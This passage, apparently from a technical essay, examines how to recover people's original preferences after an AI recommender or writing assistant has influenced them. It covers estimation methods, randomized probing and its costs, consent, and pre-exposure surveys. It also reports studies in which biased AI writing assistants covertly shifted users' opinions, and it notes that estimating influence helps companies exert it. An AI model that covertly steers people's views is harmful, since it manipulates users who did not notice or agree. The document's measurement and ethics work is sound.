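| 0.9 | 4.26 | 1.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Even a taste that never fades by itself leaves limited evidence of where it started. The first shock limits that evidence the most, because it arrives before the first reading. An analyst who knew $x_1$ exactly would still not know how much of it came from $x_0$ and how much from that shock.

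An unrecorded exposure can be worse than a shock. The definition of observability assumes that the analyst knows the inputs. In the running model, their values don't matter because the analyst can subtract their effect, but this is impossible for an input missing from the log. Suppose nobody recorded the first exposure, $u_0$. Every later reading then depends on $x_0$ and $u_0$ only through the sum $a\,x_0 + b\,u_0$. If $u_0$ could have been anything, every baseline fits the log equally well, however long the log is.

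A later gap does less harm. If only the round 3 exposure is missing, the readings from rounds 1 to 3 are still usable, and in world A they are together worth 2.0 direct readings. If the analyst knows roughly what the assistant showed, the gap acts like a shock of limited size. If the missing item's position has a standard deviation of 0.5, the shock has a standard deviation of 0.05 in world A and 0.45 in world B.

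### Changes that erase the starting taste

In the running model with persistence 0.9, two readers who start one unit apart and see the same things are 0.28 apart after 12 rounds and 0.08 apart after 24. The gap never closes completely, so accurate enough measurements could still tell them apart. Other kinds of change make different starting tastes exactly the same.

Suppose that each economics article raises a reader's taste by 0.4, up to a maximum of 1.

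| Starting taste | After one article | After two articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

After two articles, all three readers have the same taste. If the assistant then switches to sport and each sports article lowers the taste by 0.4, all three fall to 0.6 together. If the next taste depends only on the present taste and the exposure, no later observation or experiment on these readers can show where each one started. An exact measurement after the first article would have distinguished all three, but one taken after the second shows only that the reader started at 0.2 or above.

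A ceiling on the rating scale is less serious than a ceiling on taste itself. If readers can give at most five stars but their tastes keep rising, they all give five stars for a while. Their ratings differ again if their tastes fall back below the top of the scale.

Tastes that start in different places can also converge on the same point, called an attractor. If tastes above zero all end at 1 and tastes below zero all end at −1, later measurements show which subject the reader originally preferred but not how strongly. An absorbing habit, which people can enter but not leave, may erase even the evidence of which subject they preferred. For example, someone who will always open whatever is at the top of the screen makes the same choices whether they first liked economics or sport.

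The evidence disappears completely only if everything that affects the person's later behaviour, including memory, ends up the same whatever their starting preference was. A reader at the ceiling may still remember disliking economics, so asking them could help. Records from before the change and the accounts of people who knew the reader then are unaffected.

### When the answer comes from the prior

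An analyst can still produce an estimate of $x_0$ when the log contains little information about it, because most estimation methods start from a prior. This is a distribution that describes what the analyst thinks the baseline might be before looking at the log. Liu and Khosravi (2025), in *Probabilistic Formulations for System Identification of Linear Dynamics with Bilinear Observation Models*, use a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $P$, and estimate the hidden states in two passes:

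1. The forward pass, called a Kalman filter, predicts each state from the one before and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. It moves further when the prediction is uncertain and the reading is accurate.
2. The backward pass, called a Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, uses later readings to revise the earlier estimates. If the reader's taste in round 1 turns out to be higher than the prior implied, the estimate of $x_0$ also rises.

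*EM-KalmanNet* (2026) notes that this smoother has the smallest possible mean squared error for a linear model with normally distributed noise and known parameters. For the baseline, the two passes amount to a weighted average,

$$\hat{x}_0 = w\,\hat{x}_{\text{log}} + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{IP}{1+IP},$$

where $I$ is the information in the log and $\hat{x}_{\text{log}}$ is the estimate from the log alone.

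If readings have a standard error of 0.3, there are no shocks, and the prior has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, an endless log gets 92% of the weight in world A but only 48% in world B. The average estimate in world B is therefore −0.29, although the true baseline is −0.60. Changing the prior mean to 0.5 would move the average estimate to −0.03 in world B, but only from 0.52 to 0.56 in world A.

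The analyst can check in two ways whether the estimate is mostly the prior. One is to change the prior mean and see how far the estimate moves, since it moves by $1-w$ times the change. The other is to divide the variance of the smoothed estimate by the variance of the prior, which gives $1-w$ directly. A ratio near one means that the log has added almost no information.

These checks are needed even when the model fits the reader's recent choices well. *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Inference of Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models* (2019) shows that, under standard conditions, the Kalman filter's prediction error settles exponentially fast to a steady level. The prior therefore soon stops affecting the estimate of the reader's present taste, but it continues to affect the estimate of the baseline because the choices provide only limited information about $x_0$, however many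 are observed.

An estimate can also include a prior that nobody stated. When one part of a starting state is unobservable, the information matrix has no inverse, and software may add a small number to its diagonal to make it invertible. *Discovering and exploiting active sensing motifs for estimation* (2025) warns that too large a number creates "artificial" observability. The added number works like a prior and can make an unmeasured preference look measured.

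A very wide prior does not always solve the problem, because it still involves an assumption about how the starting states are related, often that they are independent. With a wide prior on tastes for economics and for long articles, for example, the analyst may be assuming that one reveals nothing about the other. Holmes (2013), in *Derivation of an EM algorithm for constrained and unconstrained multivariate autoregressive state-space*, warns that a wrong prior on the starting states can badly distort the other parameter estimates without any visible sign.

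Holmes instead treats the starting state as a fixed unknown number, which removes the prior but adds a parameter to estimate. The estimate of $x_0$ from $x_1$ can then change a lot when the other parameters change slightly. In that case Holmes suggests using $x_1$ as the starting state, but this does not help recover the baseline because $x_1$ already includes the effect of the first exposure.

Liu and Khosravi also estimate the prior's mean and variance from the log. They use expectation–maximization, which alternates between smoothing the states and updating the parameters. Each pass replaces the prior's mean and variance with the smoothed ones, so with only one reader's log, it reuses the same evidence. If the other parameters stay fixed, each pass adds $I$ to the reciprocal of the variance. In world B the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.36 after one pass, 0.16 after ten and 0.05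 after a hundred, while the log alone gives a standard error of 0.52. It is acceptable for the estimated mean to approach the log's own estimate, but the shrinking variance does not measure how well anyone knows the baseline. Holmes reports that Harvey, in a 1989 textbook, allowed only a fixed unknown starting state or a random one whose mean and variance are already known.

### Which records to keep

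The value of a log depends mainly on its records from the first few rounds. The table gives the value of different records, measured in direct readings. Every row except the last assumes no shocks and no missing exposures.

| Responses in the log | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the response to the first item, made before the item affects taste | 1 | 1 |
| All responses from round 1 onwards | 4.26 | 0.33 |
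| All responses from round 13 onwards | 0.34 | 0.00000002 |
| All responses from round 1 onwards, with the first exposure unknown | 0 | 0 |

The response to the first item is especially informative because a new user decides whether to open the first article based on the taste they arrived with. Only later choices reflect the article's effect on that taste. In world B, the first response provides three times as much evidence of the starting preference as all later responses combined.

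A system should therefore keep its earliest records of what it showed a person and how they responded, with dates and order, and store any sign-up answers separately from later edits. Otherwise an edit can destroy the most useful evidence of the baseline, as in the news app that Park audited. If storage is short, deleting some recent records would lose much less of that evidence.

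## Adding random variation to what the AI shows

Even with a careful record of the first few rounds, an analyst needs a value for influence, $b$, to work back to the baseline. The analyst can't estimate $b$ if the assistant always follows the reader's taste. Policy updates can make an estimate possible, but they are rare and the analyst doesn't choose when they happen. A company can also create the variation needed to estimate $b$ by randomizing part of what each reader sees.

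Suppose the assistant tosses a coin each round and adds $e_t = +1$ for heads or $-1$ for tails to the exposure it would otherwise have chosen, so that $u_t = 0.5\,x_t + e_t$. Without the coin, a reader with a taste of 0.6 sees an item at 0.3, and their next taste is 0.57 in both worlds. With the coin, they see an item at 1.3 after heads and at −0.7 after tails. In world A, where influence is weak, their next taste is 0.67 after heads and 0.47 after tails. In world B, where influence is strong, it is 1.47 after heads and −0.33 after tails.

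The gap between heads and tails is $2b$. The reader's existing taste can't explain it, because the coin doesn't depend on that taste. A new job, or anything else the analyst failed to measure, can correlate with the coin only by chance, and chance correlations average out over many tosses.

### How varied the exposures must be

Random variation doesn't always separate the effects an analyst cares about. Suppose the assistant shows an article and a podcast each morning, and a single coin flip decides whether both are about economics (+1) or both are about sport (−1). If readers' tastes move by 0.2 towards the topic they were shown, the article may have caused the whole shift, or the podcast may have. The article could also have an influence of 0.5 and the podcast an influence of −0.3. More mornings of data would not distinguish between these possibilities, because the two items always share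 a topic.

Engineers call the missing condition persistent excitation. Let $\phi_t$ list the quantities whose effects the analyst wants to separate. The condition is that, for some fixed $c > 0$ and every long enough trial of $T$ rounds,

$$\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_t\phi_t^{\top}\right) \ge c.$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which measures how much the least varied combination of those quantities varies. If it is zero, some combination never varies, and the log holds no evidence about its effect. For the article and the podcast, the matrices with one shared coin and with two separate coins are

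$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The shared coin gives eigenvalues of 2 and 0, because the difference between the two exposures is always zero. Two independent coins give 1 and 1. If the two coins instead agree on 90% of mornings, the condition still holds, but the analyst needs 2.8 times as many mornings to measure each influence as precisely.

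In the running model, $\phi_t$ contains the taste $x_t$ and the exposure $u_t$. Under the assistant's usual rule, $u_t - 0.5\,x_t$ is always zero, which is why worlds A and B produce the same log. With the coin, this difference equals $e_t$.

How the signal varies over time also matters. Hu and colleagues define a test signal as persistently exciting of order $n$ if the same kind of matrix, built from the signal's last $n$ values, has no zero eigenvalue. A signal that alternates between +1 and −1 has only order one, because any two consecutive values sum to zero. An analyst using it could not tell an influence that appears after one round from an opposite influence that appears after two. Independent coin tosses satisfy the condition for every order. Hu and colleagues prove that a bounded signal that takes discrete values, such as +1 and −1, and has high enough order makes a linear feedback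 loop identifiable even when the controller's behaviour would otherwise prevent it. For the running model, their formula shows that order two is enough.

### From influence back to the baseline

Suppose random shocks to the reader's taste have a standard deviation of 0.5 per round and the trial lasts 100 rounds. An earlier log gives the combined factor $a + 0.5\,b = 0.95$, though not its two parts. Subtracting $0.95\,x_t$ from the next taste leaves $b\,e_t$ plus a shock, so the average of $e_t\,(x_{t+1} - 0.95\,x_t)$ estimates $b$ with a standard error of

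$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.05.$$

The 95% range is about 0.1 either side of the estimate, so typically 0 to 0.2 in world A and 0.8 to 1.0 in world B. The first reading was 0.6, after a stock item at 1. Since $a = 0.95 - 0.5\,b$, the baseline is

$$x_0 = \frac{0.6 - b}{0.95 - 0.5\,b},$$

which lies between 0.47 and 0.63 in world A and between −0.89 and −0.36 in world B. The reader clearly preferred economics in one world and sport in the other. The range is wider in world B because persistence is lower there. Working backwards multiplies a small error in $b$ by about $0.65/a^2$, which is 0.8 in world A and 2.6 in world B.

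An analyst who only needs to know which of the two worlds the reader is in can stop much sooner. After ten rounds the standard error is 0.16, and picking whichever of 0.1 and 0.9 is closer to the estimate is wrong less than 1% of the time.

However, these ranges assume that the baseline and the first item exactly determine the first reading. If a shock of the usual size also occurred in that round, it adds an error to the estimated baseline with a standard deviation of $0.5/a$, which is 0.56 in world A and 1.0 in world B. That is far more than the remaining uncertainty about influence, and later probing can't reduce it. For a single reader, even the direction of the original preference may remain uncertain. For the average baseline of 400 new readers with independent shocks, the standard deviation of this error is only 0.03 in world A and 0.05 in world B.

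### What the probing costs readers

The random additions, or probes, work by influencing people. Each one moves the reader's taste by $b$ in one direction or the other, and 95% of that displacement carries over to the next round. Over a long trial the displacement has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{1-0.95^2}} = 3.2\,b,$$

or about 0.3 in world A and 2.9 in world B. The ordinary shocks already spread tastes by 1.6, so readers in world A would hardly notice the trial. In world B it would matter more than everything else in their lives that affects this taste. The readers who most need someone to measure the assistant's influence are therefore the ones whom the measurement disturbs most. The displacement also lasts, because an assistant that follows the reader's taste follows the displaced taste too. After the trial it takes about 14 rounds to halve.

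Smaller probes do less harm but take longer. The standard error of $b$ is $\sigma/(d\sqrt{N})$, where $d$ is the size of the probes, $N$ is the number of rounds and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the shocks. Halving $d$ therefore requires four times as many rounds to get the same standard error. Every design in the table gives a standard error of about 0.05.

| Design | Spread in world A | Spread in world B |
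|---|---|---|
| One reader, probes of 1, 100 rounds | 0.32 | 2.9 |
| One reader, probes of 0.5, 400 rounds | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| One reader, probes of 0.1, 10,000 rounds | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 100 readers, probes of 0.1, 100 rounds each | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| One reader, probes of 1, each cancelled in the next round, 100 rounds | 0.1, then 0 | 0.9, then 0 |

With daily rounds, the 10,000-round trial would take 27 years, and nobody's persistence and influence stay constant for that long.

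The last design uses a coin toss only every other round and follows each probe with one of opposite sign and 0.95 times the size. The second probe removes what is left of the first, so no displacement lasts beyond a round, and both rounds provide evidence about $b$. This doesn't require knowing $b$, but it relies on the factor of 0.95 and on the linear model. The cancellation can fail with real readers, since someone won't forget a striking article just because the next one is about sport.

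Hu and colleagues reduce the disturbance more generally. Their method forecasts how much displacement remains from earlier probes, then picks the most informative next probe that keeps the total within a limit set by the user, or no probe if none would. But the forecast depends on the influence the trial is meant to measure. With a limit of 0.5, a first probe of size 1 is harmless in world A but exceeds the limit in world B, so a cautious experimenter has to start with small probes and increase their size as the estimates improve.

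Spreading small probes over 100 people takes no extra time, but it works only if everyone has the same $b$ or the analyst wants only the average. Suppose half the readers live in world A and half in world B. The pooled trial then gives an influence of 0.5 and a persistence of 0.7, and a first reading of 0.6 implies a baseline of 0.14. The true baselines are 0.56 and −0.60, so 0.14 is wrong for every reader and also differs from their average of −0.02. Probes given to one reader must also not reach the others, as they would if readers forwarded articles to each other.

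Whether spreading the probes across many readers reduces the total harm depends on how harm grows with displacement. If harm grows with the square of the displacement, the total is the same as for one heavily probed reader. If harm is proportional to displacement, the total is ten times larger. If small displacements do no harm, the total may be zero.

People also differ in how much novelty they tolerate. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) describes a point, different for each user, past which more exploration stops being useful and engagement may fall. It warns that giving everyone the same amount can affect users unequally. Readers past that point may stop reading, and if they leave the trial more often after one result of the coin flip than the other, the comparison is no longer fair.

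### When the analyst sees only ratings

So far the analyst has read the reader's taste directly. Usually there is only a rating or a click, which depends on both the taste and the item. Sattar and colleagues supplied the theory for this case in 2024. Their model keeps the same equation for taste and adds one for the rating:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = u_t^{\top} C x_t + z_t.$$

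The vector $x_t$ can hold many tastes, and $u_t$ can hold many attributes of an item. The matrices $A$ and $B$ represent persistence and influence, $C$ links tastes to attributes, and $z_t$ is noise in the rating.

The single-taste version shows how the method works. Let the rating be $u_t x_t$ plus noise, so a reader who leans towards economics rates economics above zero and sport below it, and let a coin decide every item. Writing the present taste in terms of past items gives

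$$y_t = b\,u_t u_{t-1} + ab\,u_t u_{t-2} + a^2b\,u_t u_{t-3} + \dots + a^t x_0 u_t + \text{noise}.$$

The average of each rating times the current item and the previous round's item approaches $b$ over many rounds. Replacing the previous round's item with the one from two rounds ago gives $ab$, and the one from three rounds ago gives $a^2b$. These averages are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 in world A, and 0.9, 0.45 and 0.225 in world B. Dividing each average by the one before it gives the persistence $a$, so the ratings alone distinguish the two worlds.

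Sattar and colleagues estimate all these averages at once by least squares. They draw items independently, with mean zero and equal variance in every direction. They prove that the products of present and past items then satisfy persistent excitation with high probability in a long enough trial. The error falls as one over the square root of the trial's length, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. This rate holds even if the noise occasionally takes extreme values.

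The data may need to cover many rounds. In a simulated system with three item attributes and five hidden tastes, tracing effects back over 50 rounds meant estimating 450 numbers. The error peaked at about 500 rounds, where the number of usable ratings equals the number of unknowns, so collecting more data could make the estimates worse until that point. Tracing effects back only 30 rounds moved the peak to 300 rounds, but a short history leaves out part of the influence when tastes last a long time.

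The method recovers $A$, $B$ and $C$ only up to a change of coordinates. For example, measuring taste in units half as large doubles $x_t$ and $B$ and halves $C$, but leaves every rating the same. This does little harm here, because the rating a person would give a particular item doesn't depend on the units.

Sattar and colleagues set $x_0$ to zero, so their version has no term $a^t x_0 u_t$. An analyst who wants the baseline must restore that term, subtract the estimated effects of the exposures, and look for $x_0$ in the early ratings.

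*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to responses that depend partly on the person's state whatever the item is, as when a reader in a good mood rates everything higher. The error still falls at the same rate, and the learning results still start from zero. The paper also examines systems that try to steer the state at the same time. In ordinary linear problems, a controller can estimate the state and then act as though the estimate were exact. This can fail when the action determines how much the next measurement reveals. For example, an assistant that estimates a reader is indifferent may show a neutral item, whose rating carries no information about taste, so the estimate stays the same.

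In reported simulations, a controller that planned for what it would learn chose actions further from neutral and cut total costs by close to 40%, because it estimated the state more accurately and could therefore steer it better. With an AI assistant, an accurate estimate of $b$ similarly helps an analyst undo influence and helps a company exert it.

Much of the research on exploration is designed to serve the company's purpose. In *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025) choose items by coin toss to estimate the same averages, then commit to the sequence expected to earn the highest total rating. In the running model with positive influence, their formula gives the same top score to showing economics every time and showing sport every time. The reader's original leaning does not affect the score, because the starting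 state is again zero. The reward lost to exploration and imperfect estimates grows as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. In *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026) reduce this to about $\sqrt{T}$, so running the service a hundred times longer raises the loss about 10-fold instead of 22-fold. They plan items in short blocks, choosing the block that could plausibly earn the most and revising the estimates after each one.

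The method that chooses items based on earlier ratings is less suitable for recovering a baseline. Its choices can be correlated with earlier shocks to the person's taste, and the proof has to handle that correlation separately. It also shows items less often when they look unrewarding, even if they would reveal the most about influence. Choosing by coin flip is more wasteful, but the analysis is simple and the result is hard to dispute.

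All of this assumes that exposure shifts a taste without changing how long tastes last. If a gripping article also makes an existing taste last longer, every combination of past items can have its own effect. *Finite Sample Identification of Partially Observed Bilinear Dynamical Systems* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of unknowns then grows exponentially with the length of the history. With three attributes and six past rounds, each quantity measured has 4,098 unknowns, compared with 54 in the simpler rating model.

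### Users who misread their own experience

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a different obstacle, which is that users may misperceive the results of their own choices. A simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown success rate. The user holds a belief about each option's success rate, draws one random guess from each belief, and picks the option with the highest guess. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

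In one version, the user registers a real success as a success with probability $p$ and a real failure as a success with probability $q$, whatever they already believe. An option with success rate $\mu$ then seems to succeed at the rate

$$\nu = p\,\mu + q\,(1-\mu).$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.15$, options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to a biased user to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, but whose options really do succeed at the second set of rates, would have the same chance of each impression and so would update and choose in the same way every round. Both users are therefore equally likely to produce any given record of choices, and no analysis of that record can tell which user produced it better than guessing would.

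The two users can have very different interests. With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.8$, another case that Biechy and colleagues test, the best option seems the worst to the biased user, who tends to settle on whatever serves them least. Their record looks like that of someone who found what they wanted.

Simulations agreed with the proof. With 10,000 records of each type and up to 800 choices per record, two standard classifiers and an approximation of the best possible rule all scored 0.500. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored between 0.488 and 0.507.

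Biechy and colleagues then show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by intervening. In their model, the more confident users are in an option, the more likely they are to register its failures as successes. Some get permanently stuck on a poor option, and in one simulation biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones by round 1,000. To test for the bias, the observer makes the user's favoured option fail every time. An unbiased user loses confidence and switches to another option, while a biased one keeps choosing the same one.

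When the observer dictated both the choice and the failure, 16 rounds were enough to classify 95% of users correctly as one type or the other, though the theory guaranteed success only after 260. When users chose freely and the observer only made the favoured option fail, it took 27 rounds, but unbiased users went through about 10 failures instead of 16. For one weaker form of the bias, this gentler method did not separate the two types within 600 rounds.

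The impossibility proof and the successful test concern different biases, and the test doesn't always solve the problem in the proof. If $q = 0$, users miss some successes but recognise every failure. A forced failure then looks the same to the biased user and the unbiased counterpart, so the test can't distinguish them. If $q$ is above zero, forced failures affect the two differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't work out how many would be needed to tell them apart. They also leave open whether confirmation bias could be detected just by watching users, without forcing failures.

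Even a successful test would only classify how someone learns, without giving the baseline, and the result would depend on the assumed model of learning. For example, a reader who keeps opening economics articles after a run of dull ones may be discounting the evidence, acting out of habit, or interested enough in economics to put up with them.

Biechy and colleagues suggest that data from many users in a shared environment might show what that environment is like, so observers would need to intervene only with the few users who remain ambiguous. But if environments can vary without restriction, an entire biased population can look like an unbiased one in a different environment.

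### Probing people truthfully and with consent

Biechy and colleagues don't propose using forced failures on the public. They consider even 16 in a row far too disruptive because people would become frustrated, lose trust or leave. They also write that "fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited". They ask for consent, low stakes, evidence that participants can verify, and a rule for stopping once the information no longer justifies the burden. They want randomised controls as well, because someone who abandons a failing option may be tired or annoyed rather than persuaded.

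Choosing at random between real articles involves no false outcomes, so an honest trial of influence is fairly easy to describe. Before the trial starts, the company tells readers that about one suggestion in five will be chosen at random for a fixed period, and explains why. Readers can refuse or leave at any time without losing the service. The trial includes only items that the editors would willingly recommend, and excludes topics such as gambling or self-harm. The company caps the size of the probes and agrees not to use the estimates to make its suggestions more persuasive. Because it probes only one round in five, the trial needs 500 rounds to reach the precision that 100 would give if every round were probed.

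It is harder to decide whether to label the random items. Readers may discount an article marked "chosen at random", and the trial would then underestimate the influence of ordinary suggestions. A reasonable compromise is to tell readers beforehand what share of items will be random and afterwards which ones were.

A truthful version of the forced-failure test would use failures that really happened. If volunteers trust a columnist's economic forecasts, the assistant could offer a randomly chosen half of them the columnist's full record now, with links to check it, and offer it to the rest later. If the record is good, there is no failure to show, and the volunteers' confidence was justified.

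Consent also affects who takes part and when. *Exploration on Demand* (2025), a proposal to let users control exploration, used language models to judge which recommendations users would prefer. Given only ten past interactions, the models picked lists without exploration in 51.7% or 62.3% of cases, depending on a setting. Given fifty, they picked lists with exploration in 72.7% or 60.8%. If people share the models' preferences, newcomers will be the least willing to join a trial, and their first rounds matter most for the baseline. The volunteers may also be people who enjoy surprises, so an analyst who applies their $b$ to everyone else needs some reason to think that others respond the same way.

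## Measuring people before exposure and keeping a comparison group

Random probing measures influence, and the analyst must then infer the baseline from it. Asking readers what they want the day before they start using the assistant avoids that inference. When tastes fade quickly, one such answer reveals more about the baseline than a log of later choices, however long. But nobody can ask about everything, and asking can change the answer.

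### What to record before the first output

The simplest record is a set of stated preferences, and its main weakness is that it covers only what people were asked about. If a company asks new readers about economics and sport, and the assistant later gives them a taste for gardening or for angrier headlines, the company will have no baseline for the change. A longer questionnaire can cover more topics, but it stops helping once people tire of answering.

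Researchers can cover more topics by asking each person about only a few. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions, drawn at random from a list of 100. That comes to about 45 people per proposition, enough for a rough average on each, but it leaves no baseline for each person on the other 97. The participants also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words before they saw any AI text. Free writing can capture concerns missing from the questionnaire, as long as the writer thinks of them.

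Behaviour recorded elsewhere, such as library loans or magazine subscriptions, can cover matters that nobody thought to ask about, but it is harder to interpret. Someone may have borrowed cookery books because the library had little on economics, and a family account mixes several people's tastes. If the record comes from another app with its own recommender, it also reflects that recommender's influence.

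A system can also record a person's decision just before showing its advice, then compare it with their decision afterward to measure the effect of that advice. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. But each person did this 300 times with a biased AI, and their own judgements became more biased as a result. A first answer on trial 200 could therefore already reflect the advice from the 199 earlier trials. The researchers used 150 trials that each person completed before seeing any AI answers as a baseline.

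Everyday writing tools give people little time to decide what they think before seeing a suggestion. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that offered text whenever the writer paused, typically for about two seconds. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Although writers felt in full control throughout, they often started judging a suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas, then built on it. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

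A log of such a session may contain no unassisted opinion, because the writer had not formed one when the first suggestion appeared. Mor Naaman, who worked on that study, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). An assistant could invite its users to do the same and keep their notes, which would be a better record of their starting views than anything it later inferred from the essay.

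### When asking changes the answer

People who tell a researcher that social media is good for society may stick to that answer when they would otherwise have changed their minds. For this reason, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) did not ask participants for their opinions before an AI assistant helped them write about social media. It asked them afterwards what they had believed at the start. The assistant had affected these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so subtracting them from current opinions would probably hide part of the shift.

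Practice can also change answers. In the experiment with faces, participants began with a small bias that disappeared during the 150 baseline trials, before the AI gave any answers. An analyst who used only the first few trials as the baseline would have mistaken this change for an effect of the AI.

The wording of a question also affects how people answer it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people answer preference questions without changing what they want. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Participants learned a simple driving game in which they lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short paths.

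A person can judge a car's path by the points it has collected so far or by how close it comes to the best possible play. The two standards give different results when, for example, one car picks up a coin while driving away from the goal and the other drives straight toward the goal. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so a difference between groups would show a change in how people answered rather than in what the game rewarded.

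One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers towards counting points by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In a version of the game with random jumps, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers by a statistically significant amount towards a standard the researchers had not been aiming for.

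Training had stronger effects. People taught to use either standard followed it more closely than untrained people did. When they then judged paths in a different game, only the habit of counting points carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the other standard was too tiring to apply. The wording and training groups had only nine or ten people each, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

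A baseline should include the exact question and instructions given for each answer, and the follow-up should repeat them word for word. If a company asks new readers which articles they "prefer" and a year later asks which are "better for you", the answers could differ even if the assistant had no influence.

### Separating the effect of asking from the effect of the AI

In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that measures both effects. It assigns people at random to four groups, so that half of them answer questions beforehand and half of each half then receive the exposure. Everyone answers afterwards. Suppose the company does this with its readers and gets these average tastes for economics at the end:

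| | Exposed to the assistant | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Asked beforehand | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Not asked beforehand | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Suppose also that the readers whom the company asked beforehand averaged 0.15 at that point.

Among readers who answered no early questions, the assistant raised the average taste by 0.30, which is its influence under ordinary conditions. Among unexposed readers, the early questions alone raised the average by 0.05, perhaps by making them think about economics. Answering the early questions halved the assistant's influence to 0.15.

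The design also measures natural drift. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so readers who received neither the questions nor the assistant would also have averaged about 0.15. They ended at 0.20, a drift of 0.05.

A company that only surveyed its users before and after they used the assistant would see a rise from 0.15 to 0.40. It could not tell that drift caused 0.05 of that rise, the first survey 0.05 and the assistant 0.15. It also could not tell that the assistant has twice as much influence on people who never took the first survey.

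### Experiments with AI writing assistants

Recent experiments on writing assistants use parts of this design. In the 2023 social media experiment, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned 507 to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media and 491 to write with one that criticised it. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction.

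The effect on the posts was more than twice as large, about 0.5 standard deviations. Convenience explains some of this, because the assistant had the largest effect on people who finished quickly. An analyst who treated the posts as a direct record of opinion would therefore have greatly overestimated how much opinions had changed.

Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with their assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

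*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some used an autocomplete tool that favoured testing, and some wrote without the tool after reading a list of the AI's arguments. On a five-point scale, users of the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The tool also had more effect than the list, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

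The other experiment measured the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks beforehand. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not change. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. According to Science News, about three-quarters of the people who received AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Asking users whether an assistant has influenced them therefore cannot replace measuring their opinions before they use it.

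These two experiments also give some evidence about how asking people for their opinions beforehand affects them. People who answered questions and then wrote alone weeks later did not shift, so asking and natural drift together had little effect on them. Stating an opinion in advance did not stop the assistant from influencing people, though it may have weakened that influence. Comparing the two experiments can't show whether it did, because they used different topics and different AI models.

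A four-group experiment could show whether asking people questions beforehand changes the assistant's influence, but it would need many people. With 1,000 participants in four equal groups, the estimate of that change has a 95% margin of about 0.25 standard deviations, which is larger than the whole shift in opinion in the 2023 experiment. Cutting the margin to 0.06 would take about 16,000 people. Until someone runs such an experiment, leaving several weeks between the questions and the first exposure is a sensible precaution.

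### From a group's average to one person's baseline

Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average influence, but it reveals much less about any one person. Of every 100 people who used the favourable assistant in the 2023 experiment, 45 said that social media is good for society, and about 35 would have said so without it. If the assistant never put anyone off social media, 10 of the 45, or 22%, changed their answer because of it. But it may have persuaded more than 10 and put others off. The percentages alone do not rule out even the far-fetched case in which it persuaded all 45 and changed the answers of all 35 who would otherwise have said "good".

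The same problem arises on the taste scale. Suppose exposed readers average 0.5 and unexposed readers average 0.2, so the assistant raised the average by 0.3. It may have moved every reader by 0.3, or it may have moved three in ten by 1.0 and left the rest unchanged. Without the assistant, a reader now at 0.8 would be at 0.5 if everyone moved equally, or at either −0.2 or 0.8 if only some did. These figures describe where the reader would be today, so recovering the baseline also requires removing natural drift.

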